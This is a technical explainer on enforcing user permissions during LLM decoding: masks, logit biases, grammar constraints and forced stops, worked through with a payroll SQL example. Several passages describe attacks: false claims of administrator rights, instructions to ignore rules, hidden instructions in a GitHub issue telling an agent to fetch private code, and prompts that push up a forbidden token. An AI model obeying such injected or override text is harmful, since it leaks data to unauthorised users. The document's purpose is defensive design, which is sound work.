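# Enforcing permissions token by token during language model generation: hard blocks, soft biases and forced stops

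## How a model picks its next token, and where a permission can act

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token, and it can change the scores before it picks. Developers mostly do this to control format, length or repetition, but they can also do it to enforce a permission policy, which is the set of rules for what a given user, or a software agent acting for one, may see or do.

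*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setting where permissions are needed: one model serves people with different privileges and draws on restricted knowledge sources, so it can easily reveal to one person information that only another may see. As the model picks each token, software can set a forbidden token's logit to minus infinity so that the model can never pick it (a hard block), subtract a finite amount from the logit to make the token less likely (a soft bias), or block everything except the token that ends the output (a forced stop). The main alternative is to leave generation alone and check the finished text or action.

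### From scores to a token

Suppose an assistant turns staff questions into database queries, and the user asking is not allowed to see individual salaries. The assistant has started a query on a table of employees and must now name a column. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, but suppose that only four are plausible here and that each column name fits in one token. The model gives "salary" a logit of 4, "area" 2, "status" 1, and the end-of-sequence (EOS) token 0.

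Logits have no natural unit, and only the differences between them matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The four exponentials are about 54.6, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 65.7. Dividing each by that total gives "salary" a probability of about 0.831, "area" 0.112, "status" 0.041 and EOS 0.015. A gap of 2 between two logits makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as the other, whatever else is in the vocabulary. Any finite logit, however low, gives a token a probability above zero.

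The simplest method is greedy search, which always picks the most probable token. Hugging Face's *Controlling Language Model Generation with NVIDIA's LogitsProcessorZoo* (2024) shows it completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and warns that greedy search can make longer text generic or repetitive. In the payroll example, greedy search would pick "salary" every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the assistant would write "salary" in about 83 of 100 runs and one of the other three tokens in the rest.

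The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by T before the softmax, so a T below 1 widens the gaps between logits and a T above 1 narrows them.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.579 |
| area | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| status | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.129 |
| EOS | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.078 |

Temperature never changes the ranking. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy search.

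Most systems also trim the list of candidates before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the example at T = 1, a top-k of 2, a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1 all keep only "salary" and "area". These filters remove unlikely nonsense from the bottom of the list, but enforcing a permission often means removing the most probable token.

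The EOS token has a logit and a probability like any other token, and the output ends when the software picks it. In the example, the assistant has a 1.5% chance of stopping before it names any column. Developers already use the EOS token to control answer length. One processor in the NVIDIA collection that Hugging Face presents raises the token's probability to shorten an answer or lowers it to lengthen one.

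### The logits processor and its place in the order

A logits processor is code that runs at each step and may change the logits. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, which documents the company's Transformers library, defines a processor as something that takes the token numbers so far and the current scores, and returns processed scores. The library can give the developer the model's original scores and the processed scores, both from before the softmax. vLLM is a widely used open-source model server, and an older edition of its *Custom Logits Processors* documentation gives practically the same signature for a processor that handles one request at a time.

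In the payroll example, the processor receives the tokens of the half-written query and four numbers, and returns four numbers. Nothing in those inputs identifies the user or describes the database's contents.

A production server handles many requests at once in a batch. According to the current edition of the vLLM page, processors work on a table of logits that covers the whole batch, with a mapping from each row to its request. The server loads its processors when it starts and cannot add one for a single request. One processor therefore has to enforce permissions for all users, looking up each request's settings and resetting them when a new request takes over an old one's slot.

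Where the processor sits among the other steps matters too. The documentation of the vLLM sampler gives this order:

1. restrict the candidates to a list of allowed tokens, if the request has one
2. exclude banned words
3. run the processors that can change which token ranks first
4. apply penalties for repetition
5. take the top token if the request uses greedy search
6. otherwise divide by the temperature, apply min-p, then top-k and top-p, and draw

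A permission rule belongs early in that list. If a top-k of 1 ran first, only "salary" would remain, and a block on "salary" would leave the software with nothing to pick. If the block runs first, top-k keeps the highest-scoring token left, "area". Later steps also can't undo an early hard block, because minus infinity divided by any temperature is still minus infinity.

vLLM has a further reason to care about placement. vLLM's *Logits Processors* separates processors that can change the top-ranked token from those that cannot, such as min-p, and the engine skips the latter when every request in the batch uses greedy search. Its example of a processor that it must never skip is one that masks every token except EOS to force an ending. A permission block is of the same kind, and a developer who declared it wrongly would see it vanish under greedy search.

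Other libraries order the steps differently. *Sampling parameters*, from the documentation of the mistral.rs library, puts temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, and repetition penalties last. *Sampling args in llama-server*, a blog post on another popular server, lists a default chain that begins with penalties and ends with temperature. The order can change which tokens remain. With T = 2 and a top-p of 0.9, vLLM flattens the distribution before it filters, so "salary", "area" and "status" all remain. In a chain with temperature at the end, top-p works on the unflattened probabilities and keeps only "salary" and "area". Anyone who moves a permission rule to another library should check the order again. The same applies after an upgrade within one library, since vLLM's developers describe parts of its processor design as still in progress.

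### What a permission adds to ordinary content control

Most published uses of logits processors apply the same rule to every user. For example, the NVIDIA collection has one processor that forces a fixed closing phrase and another that limits the answer to the options of a multiple-choice question.

A permission depends on who is asking. If the head of payroll asks the assistant the same question, "salary" is the right column. The tokens so far and the four logits are the same, but the processor's correct output is different. Users with different permissions must get different answers to the same input, a requirement that *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts at the centre of access control for language models. The processor therefore needs the user's identity and what the policy allows that user, neither of which is in its standard inputs.

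That information cannot safely come from the conversation. A user can type that they are the head of payroll, but the model receives this as just more text. Sun and colleagues tested similar attacks, using prompts with false claims of administrator rights or instructions to ignore the model's rules. When permission rules in the model's instructions were the only protection, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model disclosed restricted information in 14.0% of cases under attack, compared with 9.0% in the ordinary test.

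The restriction can't come from the user's software either. In an example from NVIDIA's *Custom Logits Processing*, the client's request contains the ID of the token to ban. This is convenient for content control, but for a permission it would let the restricted person write the restriction or leave it out. A trusted component between the user and the model server has to take the user's identity from an authenticated login, fetch the policy, and fill in the settings itself, discarding whatever the client sent in that field.

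Research on permissions tends to assume that this component exists and works. Zhang and colleagues assume that no one steals credentials, impersonates a user at login or tampers with the policy. Sun and colleagues take the user's permission state as given and list that as a limitation, because real policies may also depend on the current task or on an outside policy engine. A logits processor depends on the same assumption, because if the login system misidentifies the user, even a correct token rule will enforce the wrong policy.

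### Where a permission can be enforced

The token choice is one of five places where a system can apply a permission. The others are the data that goes into the prompt, the model's weights or internal activations, the finished output, and the database or tool that the model calls.

Controlling the data in the prompt is the most familiar of these. A search system that feeds documents to the model can leave out whatever the user may not read, and the model cannot copy from a document it never received. In tests by Sun and colleagues, two models given medical records with restricted fields in the prompt and no permission rules disclosed restricted information about 97% of the time. Withholding data doesn't solve the payroll case, because the prompt need not contain any salaries. An assistant that has been told the column exists can write a query that fetches them.

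Other researchers put the permission inside the model.

- Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, work on the weights, with three mechanisms built on parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of parameters instead of the whole model), so that a model trained on an organisation's separate stores of data respects their access rules when it answers.
- PERMIT, the system by Sun and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and shifts the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes on the way to the logits, along a few learned directions tied to each permission, which cut disclosure from 9.0% to zero on the Llama model and from 42.2% to 2.5% on a Qwen model, compared with written rules in the prompt.
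- Activation-Space Anchored Access Control (AAAC), by Zhang and colleagues, needs no training and steers the hidden states towards the average pattern for the user's own permission and away from the patterns for the others, after which attacks that impersonated another role still succeeded about 9% of the time on a Llama model, down from 28% with written rules.

These are large improvements over instructing the model to comply, but the rates were measured on particular test sets. Sun and colleagues say their method offers no formal security guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. Steering changes what the model tends to write, so it can still fail on an input that nobody tested.

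At the token choice, software acts on the scores after the model has computed them. If a rule removes the token "salary", the model can't output it at that step, however high its score was and whatever prompt produced that score. But the rule can use only the text so far and the candidates for the next token.

A check on the finished output can examine the whole query, including the parts that come after the column name. Zhang and colleagues say that rule-based filters on inputs and outputs make answers less useful and remain vulnerable to prompt tricks, but they base this on earlier work. Their main results compare against prompts alone, so their own experiments don't settle the question.

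The database can also block access. If the assistant runs its query under the user's own account, and that account has no right to read the salary column, the query fails however the model phrased it. This control is hard to improve on for the payroll example, because the database holds both the data and the access rights, and enforcement doesn't depend on interpreting text. But database permissions only control queries to the database. They can't stop the model from outputting a salary that is already in the prompt or that it memorised in training.

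## The case for hard blocks

A database can reject a forbidden query, but some permissions aren't enforced by a database, and some developers would rather the model never wrote the query at all. They want unauthorised output to be impossible, but a written instruction only makes it unlikely.

The company .txt argues for hard blocks. It sells software that constrains what language models can output, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. In *The control layer for AI*, a post on the company's site, Louf objects to the usual practice of generating an output, checking it, and trying again if it fails. Louf says this gives only a probabilistic "will not", which is a weaker guarantee than "cannot".

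Most of the post's examples are permissions. If company policy caps refunds at $500, the software lets the model write only amounts from 0 to 500. If an employee may see sales data for the eastern region only, the software looks up the employee's role and builds a rule that requires every query to filter for that region. An agent that reads a public GitHub issue containing hidden instructions to fetch private code can't obey them, because the tool for private repositories is missing from the calls it can write. Louf adds that a security team can inspect rules like these before release. The team could also read a prompt, but they couldn't tell from it what the model will do.

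The post reports no tests of these designs, so the case for them has to rest on how masking works and on other people's experiments. One of those experiments shows why an instruction is a weak substitute for masking. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions not to use a particular word, on 2,500 prompts that each invite a single-word answer. When the model initially gave the forbidden word a probability of 0.8 or more, the instruction cut that probability by 0.90 in the cases where it worked and by only 0.19 in the cases where it failed. The token "salary" in the payroll example starts at 0.831, so a cut of 0.19 would leave it at about 0.64, still the most likely choice.

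### The mask and what it leaves

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write a hard block as a list of numbers that the software adds to the logits. Let A be the set of tokens allowed at the current step. The mask m is then:

mᵢ = 0 if token i is in A, and mᵢ = −∞ if it is not

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the blocked tokens drop out of the softmax and the allowed ones share the whole probability:

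qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ∈A exp(zⱼ) for every token i in A, and qᵢ = 0 for the rest

In the payroll example, blocking "salary" leaves exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.1. Dividing by that sum raises "area" to 0.665, "status" to 0.245 and EOS to 0.090. The 83% probability of "salary" is split among the other three in proportion to their original probabilities, so "area" is still about 2.7 times as likely as "status".

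Blocking the forbidden word raises the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token along with the other remaining tokens. The chance that the assistant stops before it has named any column rises from 1.5% to 9%, although the rule was only meant to protect salaries. This is a reason to control more than the one forbidden word.

### From a list of words to a grammar

The simplest rule is a fixed blocklist, which blocks the same tokens at every step. It suits a game like Taboo, where the player must describe a target word without using certain other words, because those words don't change during the round. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game.

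A list of blocked tokens is a poor way to enforce permissions. If it blocks "salary" everywhere, it also blocks the word in "I can't show you salary data". It misses "Salary" with a capital letter, or the same word spelled out in smaller tokens, unless it includes those too.

An allowlist blocks tokens by default instead of allowing them. When the model has to generate a column name, the software allows only the names this user may see. In the example, this also blocks the EOS token, because it isn't a column name.

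| Token | No rule | Blocklist: "salary" | Allowlist: "area", "status" |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.831 | 0 | 0 |
| area | 0.112 | 0.665 | 0.731 |
| status | 0.041 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| EOS | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0 |

An allowlist is a safer default for access control than a blocklist. If someone forgets an entry on it, a user loses a column they were entitled to and will probably complain, whereas a missing blocklist entry can let restricted information out without anyone noticing. But an allowlist needs a point in the output where the options are few enough to write down, so it suits queries, tool calls and form fields better than ordinary prose.

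Both lists so far treat each name as one token. Real names often span several tokens, and different names can start with the same one. Suppose the employee table also has the columns home_city and home_address, and the user may see only home_city. The model writes these names as "home" followed by "_city" or "_address". Blocking "home" would remove both columns. Blocking "_address" at every step would also remove office_address, which the user may be allowed to see.

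A prefix tree, or trie, solves this. It stores the permitted names as paths of tokens, and names that start the same way share a branch until they differ. The software follows the tree as the model writes:

1. The query needs a column name. The tree has three first branches, "area", "status" and "home", so the software masks every other token, including "salary".
2. The model picks "home", and the software moves down that branch. The only way on is "_city", so it masks "_address" and everything else. If the model gave "_address" a logit of 3 and "_city" a logit of 1, and nothing else was plausible, it would have written the forbidden name in 88% of runs. With the mask it writes "_city" every time.
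3. "_city" completes a permitted name. The software now allows only what can follow a column in a query, such as a comma or the word FROM. Without this last check, the model could carry on and turn a permitted name into a longer, forbidden one.

Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) use such a tree in PCC-SQL, the system they present in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*. Their tree has extra branches for different capitalisation and leading separators. The software doesn't need to reread the whole query to find the allowed tokens either. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) treats a list of names as a small formal language, so the allowed tokens depend only on the current state of the automaton that recognises that language.

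A trie is a simple case of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) describes a method in which the software permits a token only if the automaton has a valid move for it from its current state. This is enough for the format of an API call or a series of fields in a set order, but not for nesting, such as a query inside a query inside brackets, because a finite automaton has no separate memory for how many brackets are open. A pushdown automaton, which software can build from a grammar, adds that memory as a stack.

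These machines allow the same word to be permitted in one place and blocked in another. With PCC-SQL, for instance, a user can get the average of a salary column while the mask blocks that column everywhere else in the query.

In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) automatically translated published web API specifications into regular expressions, which a finite automaton can check, and used them as masks while models wrote code to call the APIs. Their main test set had 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Illegal URLs, request methods and arguments fell to zero. An API specification is the same for everyone, unlike a permission policy, but the mask would work the same way if the specification listed only the calls that one user may make.

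Some sets of allowed tokens can't be written down in advance. A program can declare a variable in one line and use it in the next, so the list of valid names grows while the model writes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, rebuild the relevant part of the grammar during generation from the names that exist at that point. In one example, a rule that accepted any identifier left 32,451 possible first tokens, and a small model invented a name the program had never declared. When the rule accepted only declared names, the model had to choose one of those. The paper also proves that no finite collection of grammars with fixed lists of names can exclude every undeclared name without ever blocking a valid one.

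The same approach would suit an agent whose permissions depend on what it has already done. Louf proposes a coding agent that can write a "commit" call only for a file that already has a passing test result. The software would have to update the allowed set after each tool call and take the test result from the tool itself, because the model's own text could contain a made-up one.

### What the guarantee covers

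Let L be the set of complete outputs that the rule permits. A partial output is completable if some continuation would put it in L. At each step, the mask allows an ordinary token only if the text would still be completable after adding it, and allows EOS only if the text is already in L. Alpay and Senturk prove that, under this mask, every output that ends in EOS is in L.

Generation starts from an empty text, which is completable as long as L has any members, and every allowed token keeps the text completable. The software allows EOS only when the text so far is in L, so any output that ends with EOS is in L.

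This argument doesn't depend on probabilities, so as long as the prompt can't change L, it holds for any model and any prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used models with 0.6 billion to 236 billion parameters, and none of them could generate an undeclared name.

This assumes that the software computes the mask correctly, which is hard because a model's tokens don't line up neatly with the words of a grammar. One token may contain the end of a column name and the comma after it, for example. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, point out that soundness depends on working out this alignment, and that doing so efficiently is difficult. Alpay and Senturk show that two grammars that allow the same set of strings always produce the same masks, so a developer can rewrite a slow grammar without changing anyone's permissions.

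The theorem covers only which strings can come out, not what they mean, and for permissions that is the largest gap. Suppose the grammar for Louf's regional rule requires every query to contain the condition region = 'East' but lets the model add further conditions after it. The model could then add OR region = 'West', and the database would return both regions. The mask would have correctly enforced a badly written grammar. Louf more or less concedes this, since his approach has auditors check whether the developers specified the allowed behaviour correctly. That is a better question than whether the model will comply, because people can answer it by examining a finite set of rules, although they can still get it wrong.

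The theorem doesn't guarantee that the output is useful, either. A query that returns each employee's area is permitted but doesn't answer a question about pay. Maninger and colleagues found that masking raised average correctness on their main test set by 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the call the prompt already contained. Those gains came from ruling out calls that could never have worked. Permissions often rule out the call that would have worked best, so there's no reason to expect the same gains from enforcing them. Masking can also distort the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs, and soundness doesn't prevent that.

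The theorem also does not guarantee that generation will end. If a grammar allows any number of columns in a query, the model may keep adding them until it reaches the server's length limit. The output then stops without an EOS token and may be an incomplete query. A stricter mask can count the remaining tokens and block any token that would leave too few to complete a permitted output.

### Blocking personal data by its format

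Ordinary prose has no grammar that specifies everything a user may read. Personal data looks like the best candidate for a hard guarantee in prose, because much of it has a recognisable format.

*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes a mask to keep personal data out of a model's output. The software searches a rolling window of recent text for email addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and payment card numbers. When it detects one of these patterns, it masks the tokens that would continue the pattern. The argument for acting this early is that many systems stream text as the model writes it, so a filter on generated text may find a card number after the user has already seen it.

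The method was tested on synthetic data with 14 types of personal information. The prompts included reworded requests, requests for whole records, and prompts that supplied the true beginning of an item. The abstract reports a "substantial" reduction in leakage and "competitive" latency but gives no figures for either. It also claims "provable privacy guarantees".

One could prove that the method never outputs a string that matches its patterns. This would be the soundness result again, with L as the set of all texts free of matches. If the method substantially reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, such a proof can hold only if the patterns miss the remaining leaks.

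Pattern matching can miss some card numbers. *Sensitive Data Detection with High-Throughput Neural Network Models for Financial Institutions* (2020) gives a pattern that matches 15 consecutive digits starting with 34 or 37, or 16 starting with 4, 5 or 6. By itself, this pattern doesn't match a card number with a space after every fourth digit, or one written out in words.

Developers can widen the patterns, but wider patterns block more harmless text. *Securing Data Platforms* (2023) warns that a pattern for any 16 digits has a high rate of false positives, because many 16-digit strings aren't card numbers. The bank account pattern in the 2020 paper is broader still. It matches any 10 to 18 digits in a row, which would include many phone numbers and order numbers. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) states more generally that regular expressions match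 structured data deterministically but produce many false positives and do poorly on unstructured formats.

A hard block that relies on patterns or lists can miss personal data they don't cover, as happened with a support assistant at a government agency. *RAGAL* (2026) describes how the assistant's developers replaced personal data in old support tickets before it could retrieve them. They were masking source documents rather than blocking tokens, but their method also depended on patterns and lists of names. One pass, which used a dictionary of 417 technicians' usernames, made 64,701 replacements across 81% of the tickets, and a check found nothing left that matched the target patterns. During a live test, the assistant still gave out a technician's full name, which had appeared in free prose and wasn't covered by the username dictionary. The developers then added a second dictionary, of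 523 full names.

A token mask also has a timing problem, because a card number looks like any other number until the model has written a good part of it. If the software blocks only the last digit, the user has already seen the other fifteen and can calculate the last from them, because it is a check digit. Blocking after four digits would protect the card but would also interfere with years, prices and quantities. Email addresses pose a similar problem, because the part before the @ sign often contains the person's name.

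A block based on format also applies regardless of who is asking. The assistant may need to give a customer the company's support address, or read a customer's own email address back to them, and both addresses match the same pattern as a stranger's. A list of the addresses this user may see would be closer to a real permission. The workshop method is better understood as a guarantee about formats, which is still useful where the format is rigid and nobody has a legitimate reason to see the data.

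### When no token is permitted

Sometimes the mask blocks every token, leaving the allowed set A empty. Suppose the user in the payroll example isn't allowed to see "area" or "status" either. The query needs a column, but the policy permits none, and the mask also blocks EOS because an incomplete query isn't a valid output.

If the policy forbids every token, the formula for q has no tokens in its sum, and the softmax divides zero by zero. Software that samples from the result may crash. Greedy search could do worse and return a forbidden token, because every token ties at minus infinity and code that simply takes the highest score may pick one of them.

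A mask that looks only at the current position can also block every token by accident. Suppose the policy forbids both home_city and home_address, but the software checks only whether some column in the table starts with "home". It lets the model write "home" and must then block both continuations. A mask that tests whether the text can still be completed as permitted output would have blocked "home" one step earlier. If L has at least one member that the vocabulary can spell, an exact version of this test always leaves at least one token available. Looking ahead doesn't help if the user's policy permits no output at all.

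The software therefore has to check that at least one token is allowed before it picks the next one. If none is, it can't drop the mask and carry on, because any token it picked would be one the policy forbids. It has to report an error or end the output. PCC-SQL ends the output by forcing EOS, discards the partial query and returns a refusal.

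## The case for soft biases

A hard block can harm ordinary prose because it rules out a word completely, and many words are objectionable only in some places. The payroll assistant shouldn't put "salary" in this user's query, but it may need the word to explain why it is refusing. A soft bias makes the word less likely, but the model can still write it when nothing else fits.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) argue for soft biases in *Antislop*, which describes software that suppresses words and phrases language models overuse. They warn that a strict ban can make text incoherent where no good alternative exists. They want a model to use "tapestry" less in general but still write an essay about tapestries when a user asks for one.

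A fixed bias does not adapt to context by itself, because it adds the same number at every step. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn one set of fixed biases for a whole vocabulary and use it to improve a model's results on mathematics and reasoning tests. They also show that the ideal correction depends on the prompt and the text so far, so a fixed set can match it only if the ideal pattern is the same in every context.

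Context therefore affects the result only through the model's own logits. If the context makes a word likely enough, its logit outweighs the penalty. This is a reasonable way to decide whether an essay needs the word "tapestry", but a bad way to enforce permissions, because "salary" is likely to get its highest logit when the user asks for salaries outright.

### What a penalty does to the odds

Take a token k with logit zₖ, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The token's odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else:

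pₖ / (1 − pₖ) = exp(zₖ) / S

Adding a bias b to zₖ changes only the top of the fraction:

exp(zₖ + b) / S = e^b × exp(zₖ) / S

Adding a bias of b to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e^b, whatever else is in the vocabulary. A negative b lowers the odds, but a developer can also use a positive b to favour a permitted option.

In the payroll example, the odds of "salary" are 54.6 to 11.1, or 4.92. A bias of −3 multiplies the odds by 0.0498, which reduces them to 0.245. The new probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.197.

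If the software adds a bias b to a token's logit before dividing the logits by the temperature T, as vLLM does, the bias multiplies the token's odds by e^(b/T). The same penalty therefore has very different effects at different temperatures.

| Bias on "salary" | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.579 |
| −3 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.235 |
| −5 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |
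| −10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0002 | 0.009 |

A developer who tests a penalty of −5 at T = 0.5 will see "salary" about twice in a thousand runs. If someone later raises the temperature to 2 for more varied answers, the word will appear in one run in ten.

Greedy search always picks the top-ranked token, whatever its probability. "Salary" leads "area" by 2, so with a penalty smaller than 2 the assistant still writes "salary" every time. A penalty of 3 puts "area" on top, and "salary" never appears. This penalty works as a block only while the lead is smaller than 3. If another question gives "salary" a lead of 4, the assistant again writes it every time.

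### Why a small chance is a weak permission

Under sampling, a bias of −5 brings "salary" down to 0.032, which sounds low. But the chance of at least one leak in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.032 and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is about 96%. A bias of −10 lowers it to 2.2%, but over 10,000 attempts it rises to 89%. A busy assistant might handle that many queries without anyone attacking it, and a user who wants the data can resend the question. Each query may also include several chances for a leak, since the model could add "salary" as a second or third column.

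A developer can work backwards from the leak rate they will accept. If p is the token's current probability at T = 1 and p* is the target, the required bias is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

b = ln(p* / (1 − p*)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance of any leak in 100 queries. That allows a leak probability of about 0.0001 per query, so "salary" needs a bias of −10.8. For a 1% chance in a million queries, the bias is −20. Each further tenfold cut in the leak rate requires lowering the bias by only another 2.3, so very low rates look easy to reach.

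The formula requires p, however, and p depends on the prompt. Suppose a user finds a wording that raises the logit of "salary" from 4 to 10 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The bias of −10.8, chosen to hold the token's probability to 0.0001, now leaves it at 0.039. A hard block would make the probability zero at either logit.

The developer could choose a much larger penalty to be safe, but then the model can't use the word in harmless places either. Soft biases are attractive for prose because they still let the model use a penalized word, but for the same reason they can't reliably stop it from leaking a restricted value. That risk is tolerable when a slip does little harm, such as when a company would rather its assistant didn't bring up a competitor, but it's much harder to accept when the restricted value is someone's salary.

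### Logit bias in hosted APIs

Developers can apply a soft bias without running their own server. Cohen and colleagues note that the major inference systems and hosted APIs document a setting for it. OpenAI's API has a parameter called `logit_bias`, which takes a list of token numbers with a bias for each. OpenAI's *Using logit bias to define token probability* gives the range as −100 to 100 and says that values such as −1 or 1 have a milder effect, while −100 will "in most cases" block the token.

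A bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so in ordinary sampling nobody will ever see the token. The words "in most cases" still matter. With a bias of −100, "salary" has a logit of −96. Suppose a grammar requires a column name at this point, and another rule hard-blocks "area" and "status". The grammar blocks EOS as well, so "salary" is the only token left in the softmax:

exp(−96) / exp(−96) = 1

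The model is now certain to write the forbidden column. If the developer had used minus infinity, no allowed tokens would have been left, and the software could have stopped with an error. With a penalty of −100, the model leaks the column and the conflict between the two rules goes unreported. So −100 can't be relied on as a hard block when a developer combines `logit_bias` with a required output format.

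The parameter works on tokens, not words. OpenAI's example of banning "time" after "Once upon a" needs two entries, 2435 for "time" and 640 for the word with a space in front. Like any blocklist, a permission list would need an entry for every such variant of every restricted name.

A developer also has to check that the chosen model accepts the parameter. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, and it recommends a different interface, Responses, for new projects. Losing `logit_bias` in a model upgrade can be tolerable for a style preference, but if the setting enforces a permission, the trusted component that fills in the request should test it on each new model before any user reaches that model.

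### Antislop and backtracking

A bias on single tokens is a clumsy way to suppress a phrase, because harmless words often contain the same tokens. The sampler that Paech and colleagues built waits until the whole phrase has appeared and then goes back, a technique called backtracking:

1. The software keeps a record of each token and of the probabilities the model gave at that step, and searches the text for banned words, phrases and patterns.
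2. When it finds one, it deletes the text back to where the phrase began.
3. It lowers the probability of the phrase's first token at that position and draws again, using a min-p filter.
4. If the draw produces the same token again, the software lets the phrase through and ignores it there from then on, because otherwise it might loop forever.

A setting called ban strength, s, runs from 0 to 1 and controls the penalty:

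p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

Multiplying a token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength, and then rescaling is equivalent to adding a bias of about −23s to its logit. A strength of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a bias of about −4.6, and a strength of 1 to about −23.

In the worked example in *Antislop*, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, with "Mural" next at 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The min-p threshold is 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to be sampled. "Mural" has only about 5%, so min-p removes it, "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, and the essay continues as the user wanted.

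| Ban strength | Equivalent logit bias | "Tapestry" after the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.6 | 0.0099 | the only candidate |
| 0.4 | −9.2 | 0.000099 | behind "Mural", but still in the draw |
| 1 | −23.0 | 0.0000000001 | removed by min-p |

In the payroll query, a penalty with a strength of 0.2 cuts "salary" from 0.831 to 0.0083. That is less than a tenth of the 0.112 for "area", so min-p removes "salary" and the user gets a permitted column. But if the user had asked for salaries so plainly that "salary" had a probability of 0.99 and no other column had more than 0.0005, the sampler would have kept it, as it did with "Tapestry".

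Paech and colleagues tested for this behaviour and counted it as a success. They compared normal writing prompts with prompts that demanded a 500-word story containing the banned phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of banned phrases in normal writing but allowed them all when the prompt demanded them. At a strength of 1, it suppressed every banned phrase. An access control should do the opposite of the 0.4 setting and block most firmly when the user insists on the banned content.

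At full strength, backtracking is close to a hard block on phrases. On Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model, the backtracking sampler removed every phrase on lists of up to 8,000 entries, and GPT-5 rated the resulting text slightly above the unmodified model's. Token bans with a logit bias of −100 lowered the score from 68 to 28 out of 100 on the longest list. The sampler can also match patterns that span a sentence, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which no list of tokens can express.

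Going back to penalise a phrase after the model has written it has two drawbacks for permissions. First, the penalty falls on the phrase's first token. If the model writes home_address, the software goes back and penalises "home", which also makes the permitted home_city less likely at that point. A prefix tree would have blocked only "_address". Second, the software can't react until the whole phrase has been written, so a server that streams its output has to hold back enough text to delete the phrase before the user sees it.

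The extra work cut generation throughput by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, because most real uses wouldn't need such long lists. Their faster version also loses some speed because it generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete.

### DOMBA: a penalty from a second model

So far a developer has picked the size of the penalty, but software can also calculate it at each step from what the user is allowed to know. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), an early design of this kind, does so by comparing two models. It is meant to let an organisation train a model on internal documents with different access levels. A single model trained on everything may reveal restricted information to anyone, and a separate model for each access level has too little data to learn from.

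DOMBA divides the access levels into two groups that share no secrets and trains a submodel on each group's documents. For a user with a given access level, it then takes the submodel that wasn't trained on that level's documents and trains it on them too. Both submodels have then been trained on the documents this user may see, while any other secret appears in the training data of only one.

The system first computes each token's relative probability in each submodel. This is the token's probability divided by the geometric mean of all tokens' probabilities, which equals exp(zᵢ − z̄), where zᵢ is the token's logit and z̄ is the submodel's average logit. For each token, the system keeps the smaller of the two values, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A token therefore ends up likely only if both submodels give it a high relative probability. An ordinary average would not ensure this,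 because one submodel could make a secret likely on its own.

Suppose submodel A was trained on documents about pay and gives "salary", "area", "status" and EOS the usual logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Submodel B was not trained on those documents. It gives "salary" a logit of 0 and the other three tokens the same logits as A.

| Token | A, minus its average of 1.75 | B, minus its average of 0.75 | Smaller value | Final probability |
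|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.197 |
| area | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.534 |
| status | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.197 |
| EOS | −1.75 | −0.75 | −1.75 | 0.072 |

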